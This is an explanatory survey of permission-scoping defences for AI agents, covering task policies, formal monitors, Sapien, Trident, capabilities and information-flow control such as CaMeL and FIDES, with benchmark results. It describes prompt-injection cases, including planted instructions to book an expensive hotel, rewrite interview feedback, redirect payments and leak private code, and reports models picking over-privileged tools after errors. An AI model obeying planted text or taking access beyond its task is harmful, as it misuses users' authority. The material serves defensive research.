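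A larger data set allows a more precise comparison between permissions for a role and permissions for a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses 600 requests that employees in six departments of an invented company might give an assistant. Each request is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, drawn from 15 permissions such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan explains that the requests and labels were produced in separate steps to avoid circularity. Human reviewers checked 60 requests and, once they had settled the disagreements, agreed almost perfectly with the labels.

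Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 depending on its risk. An assistant with all 15 has a total of 31, which Noyan treats as its exposure to misuse. The main measure is

exposure removed = total weight of the withheld permissions / 31

Noyan compares two ways of withholding permissions. The first is a fixed list for each department, which contains everything that its staff might need. The second is a classifier, a small language model that reads the request and estimates how likely it is to need each permission. The classifier grants the riskiest permissions only if this estimate is at least 0.8, and the least risky if it is at least 0.4. It learned from 500 of the requests, and the other 100 served as the test:

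| Permissions granted | Exposure removed | Requests denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Department list | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier's choice | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only those on the department list that the classifier also chose | 84.4% | 23% |

The role-wide list leaves most of the exposure in place because it covers all the permissions a department's staff need between them, and a single request needs only a few of those. The share of exposure removed is misleading on its own because withholding a needed permission also raises it, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

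In the table, for example, adding the department lists to the classifier raised the exposure score from 84.2% to 84.4%. The whole increase came from two requests where the list withheld a needed permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

Noyan's figures also imply that correct permissions could remove at most 86% of the exposure. The classifier alone left an average exposure of 4.89 out of 31, of which 0.53 came from permissions that the requests didn't need. The other 4.36 came from needed permissions, so a perfect system would have to leave at least that much. A system that removed 95% would therefore be worse than a perfect one, because it could do so only by denying permissions that tasks needed. The wrongful denial rate is also misleading by itself, since an assistant with all 15 permissions has a perfect rate of 0%.

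Noyan decided before the experiments that the system could be deployed only if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of requests and had a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the requests needed, averaged here over the types of permission. The classifier reached a precision of 0.915 but denied a needed permission in 21% of requests. With only 100 test requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above the 10% limit.

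A threshold of 0.8 for every permission raised precision to 0.941 but also raised wrongful denials to 27%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, denied a needed permission in only 11% of requests at its main setting, but its precision was 0.842. No setting of either model met both conditions. If a company enforces such permissions, each wrongful denial causes the task to fail unless somebody grants the missing permission by hand.

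Noyan also tried fixed rules against risky combinations of permissions. One rule removes web access from any assistant that can also read uploaded files, because the assistant could leak them. With the classifier in place, these rules changed nothing. To imitate a failure of the classifier, Noyan applied them to the department lists alone. In the data and analytics department, they removed 13.6% of the exposure but blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks. All 28 needed the web but no uploaded files. The rules had removed web access because some other task in the department might read a file.

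All 600 requests are legitimate, so these figures don't measure how many attacks the system would stop. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description.

### Rules written before the request arrives

Policies written for each request depend on a model reading that request correctly. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times, at the setting that minimises randomness. The policies' average similarity was 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical, and 0.60 when compared by meaning. Tu and Tu cite the AuthBench test, in which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't.

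Models also make mistakes when they translate rules that people have already written. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) asked a model to turn written policies into code in a single step. When a policy allowed only the owner of a record to access it, the code omitted this condition 60% of the time. Typically, "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse. The code still runs normally, so people notice the error only if they check what the rule means.

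The main argument for writing rules in advance is that developers can check them. A developer can review a rule once, test it and correct it for every user, but few users will study a new policy each time they ask for something. In CSAgent, which Gong and colleagues built for this purpose, a model drafts the rules during development, and developers can revise them before and after release.

CSAgent deals with differences between tasks by predicting what users might want from each function. For deleting a file, it has separate rules for several intents:

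- To clean up temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough.
- To remove a specific file, the user must have mentioned it, and the system must not depend on it.
- To tidy up a collection, the file must be a confirmed duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup must exist.

When a request arrives, a model selects the intents that match it and extracts details such as a file name. Fixed code then checks each tool call against the rules for the selected intents. If no intent fits, the system asks the user or has the agent try another plan.

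Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. CSAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.2% to 2.0%. A comparison system that wrote a new policy before every action let 4.8% succeed. This is some evidence for rules written in advance, but the comparison system is not Conseca, which writes one policy per request. With CSAgent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks while under attack, 35.5% compared with 53.8% without it. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers ended a task at the first refusal instead of letting the agent or the user respond.

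CSAgent's rules are written before the user makes a request, but the permissions in force still depend on that request. In effect, developers write many small task policies and a model chooses among them. If the model picks "clean up temporary files" when the user wanted to delete one particular file, the monitor enforces the wrong rules. Choosing from a short list is easier than writing a policy from scratch, and Gong and colleagues expect that a wrong choice will usually cause a refusal instead of an unsafe action. Developers must also foresee what users will ask for. In tests on Android phone apps, CSAgent had an average of 150 policies per app, which is a lot for a person to review.

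PCAS, which its developers now call FORGE, goes further by fixing an explicit formal policy before the agent starts. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write the rules in Datalog, a language that computer scientists developed for querying databases. One rule reads:

Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).

The monitor must refuse any call to a protected service that nobody has approved. It records messages, tool calls and their results, and uses this record to evaluate the rules before each action. A denial overrides any permission. The rules are written in Datalog, which always produces a definite answer, and developers can search them for contradictions before deployment.

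Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE blocks every action its rules deny, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the monitor's record is accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the rules themselves. Palumbo and colleagues contrast FORGE with Conseca, where fixed code also enforces the policy but nothing guarantees that the model's interpretation of what the user wants is correct. The tradeoff is that FORGE can't adapt its rules automatically to a new kind of task.

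An agent with a narrow role loses little usefulness when the same rules apply to every task. In one experiment, agents answered medical questions using a drug database run by the US Food and Drug Administration. The rules required a supervisor's approval in each session and a user with the right role, whatever the question. Without the monitor, the agents consulted the database 40 times without approval in 15 runs. With the monitor, they never did. They answered correctly in all 15 runs both with and without it.

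In a simulated airline's customer service, the monitor raised the average share of successful tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, because it stopped agents from making changes that the airline's policy forbids. Some of the policy's rules depend on what the customer requested, so the same wording permits different actions for different customers. For example, the agent may add checked bags to a booking only if the customer asked for them.

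Rules set in advance can also be incomplete or wrong. *NOMOS* (2026), another system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, found candidate rules in only six of the eight sections of an airline policy. It had no check for any clause its rules left out. On 50 airline tasks, its automatic rules did not perform significantly worse than a hand-written set, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

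Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline policy into Datalog ten times. On three test tasks, the hand-written rules succeeded in all 15 runs, while the translations' success rates ranged from 53% to 100%. The main error was to demand a reason for every cancellation, although the original policy required one only for claims under travel insurance. An automatic check missed the error because its sample contained no cancellation that the agent should have allowed, so even a translation that refused every cancellation would have passed.

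They also compared hand-written rules with per-request lists on AgentDojo. For the per-request lists, a model read each request and chose which tools the agent could use, without restricting their arguments. The hand-written rules checked, among other things, whether the user had asked for an action such as a deletion and whether its target came from the request or another trusted source. The figures are averages over five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks:

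| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Tool list chosen for each request | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Hand-written rules | 57.3% | 49.4% | 0.8% |

The tool lists preserved more of the agent's usefulness, and the hand-written rules stopped more attacks. But the two methods differ in what they check as well as in when the rules were written. A list of tool names can't stop an attack that misuses a tool the task needs, whereas the hand-written rules also check arguments. Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time with model-written rules that check arguments and change during the task. Their agent was more vulnerable without the rules, with attacks succeeding 39.9% of the time, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that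 checking arguments accounts for much of the difference in security.

Most of the attacks that succeeded against the hand-written rules only made the assistant recommend a particular hotel in its answer, which a monitor of tool calls can't prevent. In three other cases, the user had asked for a hotel in Paris below a certain price, and a planted instruction told the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. The monitor allowed the call because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, the user had asked for a booking, and no rule covered price limits.

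## Rules that follow the task as it unfolds, under a fixed ceiling

Even a list of permitted calls written for a single task can be too loose or too strict. In the refund example, nobody knows the right payee until the agent has read the transactions, so a list written beforehand must either let the agent pay anyone or forbid the refund. The permissions therefore have to change during the task, based on what the agent has just learned.

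### How Sapien writes a policy

Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues published in October 2026, starts like Conseca, with a policy that a language model writes from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is a pattern of permitted sequences of calls, in a notation based on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. A simplified policy for the refund would be:

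list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient and amount from one payment in past)

The dot means "then", so the agent can't pay anyone before it has read the transactions. The label @past stores the result of the first call, and a short piece of Python code compares the proposed payment with it. If the code checked the recipient and the amount separately, an attacker who had sent the user one cent last week could collect the largest sum anyone had sent.

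For some requests, the agent can't know what the task involves until it has started. Given "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the first policy permits only the call that fetches the page and leaves a gap for later rules. The policy model then reads the page and writes those rules. This exposes the policy model to a web page, which the design otherwise avoids. Tiffany and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the user has delegated the instructions to the page, and that anyone able to edit the list could add a malicious task to it anyway. That is reasonable for a list only Bob can edit, but much less so for a page that strangers can edit.

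Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email to Alice faithfully summarises notes.md. The policy can have a separate model answer this one yes-or-no question, given only the two texts. Instructions hidden in the notes might make that model answer wrongly, but its answer can only add a restriction. Whatever it answers, the agent must still read notes.md first and can send only one email, to Alice.

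During the task, the monitor keeps every interpretation of the agent's past calls that fits the policy. Suppose the user wants an invoice from Acme forwarded to accounting and a question from Bob answered, and the agent searches the inbox twice. Either search could belong to either job, so the monitor keeps both interpretations. When the agent proposes to forward message 9, the code checks each stored result for an Acme invoice with that message number, and the monitor drops the interpretation that doesn't fit. If no remaining interpretation permits a call, the monitor refuses it and shows the agent which check failed.

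### What Sapien blocks and what it costs

In the security test, Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They then ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. An attack fails if it needs a tool that the policy forbids, and succeeds if the policy permits a known attack sequence. If neither condition applies, another model searches for a sequence that works, and the researchers decide the remaining cases by hand. They also assume that the attacker fools every yes-or-no check, and that a gap filled from text the attacker controls permits everything.

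These figures therefore measure only the policy, and aren't comparable with the attack rates in the previous section, which also depend on how often the agent obeys planted instructions. *Ajar* (2026) gives a reason to test defences this way. An ordinary test misses a flaw in the defence if the agent never happens to propose a harmful call that the defence would allow, so *Ajar* tests the defence on calls that the agent never made.

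The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy blocked:

| Test | Attack cases | Tool list written for each task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks than AgentDojo and more than 600 tools. Its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, so restricting tools by name stops few of them.

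Both columns of results are for task policies, including the tool list, which a model writes anew for every request. The list is weaker than Conseca's policies, which restrict arguments as well as tools. So the table shows how much it helps to control arguments and the order of calls once the task is known, but it doesn't show how a static list would have done.

Sapien only slightly reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, and on the full Toolathlon set their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data that wasn't available to the policy model. In one case the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

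The increase in running time is larger. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the tool list and 548 with no policy. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, the averages were 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without a policy, depending on the model. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy.

Of the attacks that Sapien let through, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent collects interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants a rejection changed into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent calls the same tool on the same file whether or not it has been hijacked, and only the text it writes differs. One AgentDojo attack asks the agent to include a certain sentence in its final answer. It accounts for 36% of the successful attacks there and, like the hotel recommendations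 in the previous section, involves no tool call to block. Better-written rules would have stopped another 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon. In these cases, the policy often named the right folder when it could have named the exact file.

### A ceiling over the task policy

Sapien has no fixed upper limit on permissions, so if the policy model permits too much, the monitor enforces the mistake. The researchers did set one limit themselves in the Toolathlon tests, where they withheld a tool for running Python programs from every agent on every task. They did so because a program can do almost anything and its effects are hard to determine from its code.

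*Trident* (2026), published in November, makes such a limit part of the design and combines it with task policies. In its main example, a manager called Jane has forwarded an email from a caterer. The user asks the agent to take care of what the email asks for, pay the invoice and let Jane know. Three layers of rules apply:

- The *root policy* covers every task. An administrator writes it before deployment, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. Here it permits payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file, and email to colleagues and vendor contacts.
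- The *task limit* comes from a model that reads the user's request. It permits one payment, and email to Jane and one vendor contact.
- The *task policy* states what the agent may do right now. At first it may only read Jane's email and reply to her.

The root policy is a ceiling in the sense used so far. (*Trident* calls the middle layer the "task ceiling", although it changes with every task.)

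The task policy grows through templates, which are rules with a blank. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account θ, provided θ comes from a vendor's record. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor copies the account number from the record into the blank, without consulting any model. If an attacker adds "our bank details have changed" and a new account number to the email, that number can't fill the blank because it isn't in a vendor's record. The email can still influence which of the three vendors gets paid, and how much, up to $5,000.

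The model that writes these rules never receives the email or the agent's proposals. The model that plans the agent's actions doesn't read the email either. It sends a third model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice, and handles longer passages without reading their contents.

### Checking that one policy contains another

Before the agent reads anything, the monitor checks that each layer stays within the one above it. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits at any point, and L(P) the set of sequences it permits. The checks are:

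A(task policy) ⊆ A(task limit) ⊆ A(root policy)

L(task policy) ⊆ L(task limit) ⊆ L(root policy)

Every permitted way of filling in a template must also lie within A(task limit). Comparing single calls isn't enough, because a policy that permits one payment and one that permits ten can have the same A and differ only in L.

The monitor looks for counterexamples with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Suppose the task limit permits payments of up to $2,500 to Panera, one of the three vendors. The solver searches for a payment that the task limit permits but the root policy forbids. It finds none, so the check succeeds. If the model had set the limit at $6,000, the solver could return a payment of $5,500 to Panera, and the model would get a limited number of attempts to repair its policy.

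For sequences, the checker lists every pair of states that the inner and outer policies can be in together. At each pair, it checks that the outer policy permits everything the inner one permits. The number of pairs is finite, so the process ends. If the solver runs out of time, the policy fails the check, so a policy that stays within its limit may be rejected. One that exceeds its limit can't pass, provided the solver is correct.

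*Trident* uses these checks to prove that every call the agent executes satisfies the root policy. The proof, which was checked with the proof assistant Lean, doesn't depend on how any language model behaves. It assumes that every call goes through the monitor, that tools' descriptions of their data are accurate, and that the administrator is right about which sources attackers can't write to. The user can approve a single call or confirm a new rule that goes beyond the task limit, but neither can go beyond the root policy.

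### When the task policy is wrong

Suppose the policy model misreads the request about the caterer and permits everything the root policy does. An attacker might then get the agent to make extra payments to real vendors or send the attendee list to the whole company. But the agent still couldn't pay the attacker's account or email the list to an outsider, because the monitor refuses such calls without asking the user. A wrong task policy can therefore make the permissions less tight, but the harms that the root policy rules out remain impossible. If the model instead permits too little, the monitor asks the user about the call that the policy left out.

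The task policy may not block a harmful action that the root policy fails to restrict. In one AgentDojo run, an attack got the agent to visit a web page because the root policy for that group of tasks let any task do so without approval.

*Trident* also comes with a new set of 45 tasks, ReplanInject, in which the text carrying the attack usually determines part of the plan as well. The researchers deliberately chose older models, since the newest ones resist the kinds of attack in such tests:

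| Model | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, *Trident* | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, *Trident*, every request approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

The last column gives results for a user who approves everything. When the user instead rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, no attack succeeded. Real users fall between these two, probably closer to the one who approves everything, given how readily users of Anthropic's programming agent approved prompts. The monitor requested approval about once per run, and fewer than one in ten requests showed the attacker's call.

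For comparison, the researchers ran Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, in a mode where a model updates the rules after reading tool results. When they approved every update, 7.0% to 41.8% of the attacks succeeded, since text planted in those results can influence the new rules. This supports hiding what the agent reads from the policy writer, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

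To test how much the root policy itself contributes, the researchers replaced it in one run with GPT-4.1. The generic replacement allowed all reading and left decisions about all writing to the task policy or the user. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, and the attack success rate with every request approved rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. On these tasks, most of the protection came from the other parts of the system. The root policy matters most when both the task policy and the user fail, and an average over 45 tasks gives little weight to that case.

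The system costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent. It also performs poorly when the text determines which actions to take and how many, completing only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks of this kind. Most of the attacks that succeeded when every request was approved were on tasks where an attacker's instruction looks like another item on the list.

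### Misreading the task

Researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries contributed to guidance that recommends the same combination, following a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. It advises developers to fit an agent's permissions to the task at hand instead of to the agent's lasting identity, to decide which actions are out of bounds altogether, and to require explicit authorisation for any widening of access. The advice is sound, but following it requires a component that can tell what the task involves, which creates new opportunities for errors and attacks.

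Surapani and colleagues warn that it is circular to let a model write the permissions that constrain it, because a manipulated prompt could then widen them. Sapien and *Trident* avoid this by giving the policy model a separate, cleaner input. But that input can still be vague. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. If the user says "handle my inbox", it permits almost any action on the inbox.

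*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that opens a permission dialog whenever a call doesn't follow clearly from the request. To test it, the researchers had to rewrite AgentDojo task descriptions that were too vague. They also kept the originals to confirm that PAuth stops and asks when given them. Asking is safer than permitting every interpretation, but people often write vague requests, so the dialog may appear often. Surapani and colleagues suggest approved templates for common kinds of task, which an expert can check once but which are less flexible.

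The policy model's other input is the tools' documentation, which Sapien and *Trident* both assume is honest. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a tool with a misleading description on a public site and waits for people to install it. The description might only make the tool sound like the best choice for common jobs, so that agents keep calling a service that charges for each use. It needn't contain anything that looks like an instruction. The paper proposes generating descriptions from the tool's code. A ceiling helps only if whoever wrote it knew what the tool really does. If a tool is described as saving a report locally but actually uploads it, an administrator who believes the description will permit the tool for every task.

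Follow-up requests are also difficult. Suppose a user has the agent pay one supplier's invoice, then says, "Now do the same for the other one." A policy model given only this sentence can't determine what to permit. It needs the earlier conversation, but by then that may contain text from an attacker's email. Christodorescu and colleagues describe changing a policy safely in this situation as an open problem, and hope for policy languages in which a program can work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges. *Trident*'s containment check is a step toward this because it compares every rule the user adds with the root policy.

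Approvals can also pile up when they stay in force after the task they were given for. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies how an attack during a later task can use them without a new permission prompt, both in 508 AgentDojo cases and in programming agents that people already use, including Codex and Gemini CLI. *Trident* limits the problem by letting each approval cover one exact call, once, and by discarding added rules when the task ends, but the user then has to answer the same question again in the next task.

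### Elastic least privilege

Another approach avoids reading the task at all. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent start with a few basic permissions and ask for more as it needs them. The owner sets an outer boundary in advance. Within it, the agent borrows each permission for a limited time and pays for it from a budget that refills slowly. The component that issues permissions charges, per minute,

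s · Σ h · w

summed over the borrowed permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, in this case access to untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside, all in one session. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price, even if the agent has given the others back, because the agent may remember what it read.

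In the worked example, a programming agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills by 5 a minute. To repair a faulty build, it first borrows the right to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it adds the right to write, which raises the rate to 14 a minute, and six minutes later it returns both. The repair uses 93 units. Borrowing both rights for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

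In a second scenario, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of its budget than the last, and too little is left for the ninth. The ban on the forbidden combination stops the agent from publishing anything, while the budget only limits how much private code it can hold and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a leak can take seconds, so a time limit doesn't protect against irreversible harm.

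The issuer's calculation uses the agent's requests and history but not the user's goal, so the scheme is largely task-independent by the definition used here, even though the permissions change from minute to minute. The permissions are tight only if the agent chooses a weak tool whenever one is enough. The numbers in the example come from a simulation with invented settings, so they illustrate how the scheme works but don't show how agents would behave under it.

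*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which Parkinson and colleagues cite, found that 6 of 11 models chose needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of cases. Its 544 simulated scenarios each offer three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. The researchers made ordinary tools fail with temporary errors and counted how often a model turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

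The 30% figure therefore applies only to agents that run into errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. In another 13 it did so after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. But errors are common in real systems, so a permission that looks harmless while everything works may get more use when something breaks.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to tell agents how powerful each tool is, as the elastic scheme would. Their follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. Although nothing enforced these privilege labels, they cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels giving an irrelevant response time did not reduce it.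 On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had each failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so in almost half of them it still used one or didn't finish.

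## Capabilities and rules about where data may flow

A task policy works only if some component interprets the user's request correctly. Two older ideas from computer security need less interpretation. One is to give a program unforgeable tokens for only the resources it should use. The other is to record where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and to use those records to decide what an agent may do with the data.

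### Tokens that both name and authorise

A capability combines the name of an object with the right to use it. Most operating systems keep the two separate, so a program asks for a file by name and the system then checks whether the program may open it. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, which describes an operating system for running many programs at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities, and each capability identifies an object, such as a segment of memory, and the ways the computation may use it. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of such systems, explains that this one mechanism was meant to handle sharing, protection, debugging and the naming of objects.

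The best-known argument for capabilities is a story Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the compiler had the right to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

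Capabilities prevent this mistake because the user has to hand over the right to use a file along with its name. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show how this works on a modern system. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a handle to it. If the launcher has only the user's rights, it can't open the billing file, so it has no handle to pass on.

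The same technique suits an assistant. Suppose a user has 300 documents in a folder and wants a summary of lease.pdf. If the assistant opens files by name, it needs the right to read the whole folder, or someone has to write a rule for this task. If the user instead clicks on the file in a dialog, the dialog can open it and give the assistant a read-only token. An attacker may plant an instruction in the lease to open salaries.xlsx, but the assistant has no token for that file. Nobody needs a central list that matches tasks to files, because the user grants permission for each task by choosing the file.

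Permissions still depend on the task under a capability system, because the agent holds different tokens for different tasks even though the same code checks them. The system leaves the decision to whoever passes the token, which works well when the user can point to the right object. In the refund example, nobody can point to the payee until someone has read the transactions. A bank could give each listed payment a token that refunds only that payment, but the assistant would then hold tokens for every payment on the list, and a planted instruction could make it use the wrong one.

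Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a stranger's text causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. They recommend tracking, at each tool call, who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the call came from. Capabilities cover only the first. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connect the two formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relate this to rules on how untrusted data may influence trusted data.

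### Capabilities for agents that write code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses capabilities in the original sense. The agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools directly. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that uses a capability it was not given. For example, a program can request access to one directory for the length of a block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to save that access for use after the block ends.

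TACIT has a reusable layer of about 1,000 lines, which covers files, networks and secret data for every agent, whatever the task. It also has a small environment for each request, which has to depend on the task. For a request to compare a set of confidential contracts, the environment contains the contract database and one output file. People review the environment before the agent starts.

The reusable layer wraps secret data in a container. The agent's code can transform the data, but only with functions that cannot access files, the network or anything else outside the container. The agent can therefore have a trusted local model summarise a contract that the agent itself never sees.

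Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model, using planted instructions or the user's own prompt to try to extract secrets such as passwords. With the container, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Agents did about as well writing Scala as they did making ordinary tool calls. In simulated customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with Scala, while the one model tested on software repair did 1.7 points worse. The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover outside programs the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

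### Labels for origin and secrecy

The container enforces a rule about data whatever the task is. Information-flow control generalises this by attaching labels to all data. An integrity label records whether a value is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. If a program computes z from x and y, then

- z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

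If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text based on both.

A designer can now write a rule such as "text from strangers may not determine who receives money". The monitor allows send_money only if the recipient's account number is trusted. In the refund example, the number comes from the bank's own record, so the payment goes through. If an email read for the inbox summary contains an attacker's account number, the monitor blocks any payment to that account. The monitor can apply this rule without information about which task is under way.

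This rule alone isn't enough, because an email could urge the assistant to refund a genuine payment that the user wanted to keep. The decision to pay must also be free of the email's influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore use two basic rules:

- An action with consequences is allowed only if the model decided on it in a trusted context, meaning that nothing untrusted was in the text it had read.
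- Data may leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

For tools that send data, satisfying either rule can be enough. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line system for agents, notes that data may then reach an unauthorised reader, but only if no attacker influenced the decision to send it.

The earlier proof that no static layer can be both sufficient for the refund and tight for the inbox summary still applies to these rules. An assistant asked for a summary could look up last week's payment and refund it by mistake before reading any email, and both rules would allow this. The rules exclude payments caused by a stranger's text, which is a narrower aim than tightness.

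The permissions also depend on the request in one respect. The user's words count as trusted, so the agent may send money to an account number given in the request, but not to the same number if it appears only in an email. One call can therefore be allowed and an identical one blocked when only the request differs, so the permissions are not task-independent by the strict definition. The rules themselves are task-independent, and applying them takes no judgement about what the user meant.

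An ordinary agent can do little under such rules. It reads emails into the same context it uses to choose its next action, so everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a send_email function that checks that the subject and body are trusted, and such an agent would always fail this check. The agent designs CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

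### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only a value of a specified kind, such as an email address.

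Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, extract Bob's email address and send Bob a message. Text planted in the channel can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but it can't add a step to the plan. Isolating the planner protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use, so CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function for that tool, which checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source blocks the message to the attacker, but it also blocks a legitimate message to Bob, because his address came from the channel too.

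CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are what information-flow researchers call labels. They describe a value but don't authorise whoever holds it to do anything.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. The monitor checks the labels of the context and the arguments before each call.

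For a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting, the steps are:

1. The planner calls read_emails, and FIDES stores the untrusted contents in a variable.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers whether anyone has proposed a meeting. Its output can only be yes or no.
3. The planner looks at this answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
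5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer in step 2 is untrusted because a stranger's email determined it, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. FIDES can record a value's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse free text. The stranger can still decide whether the event appears and what its details are.

The planner may also read a variable's full contents. The context then becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks later actions that require a trusted context.

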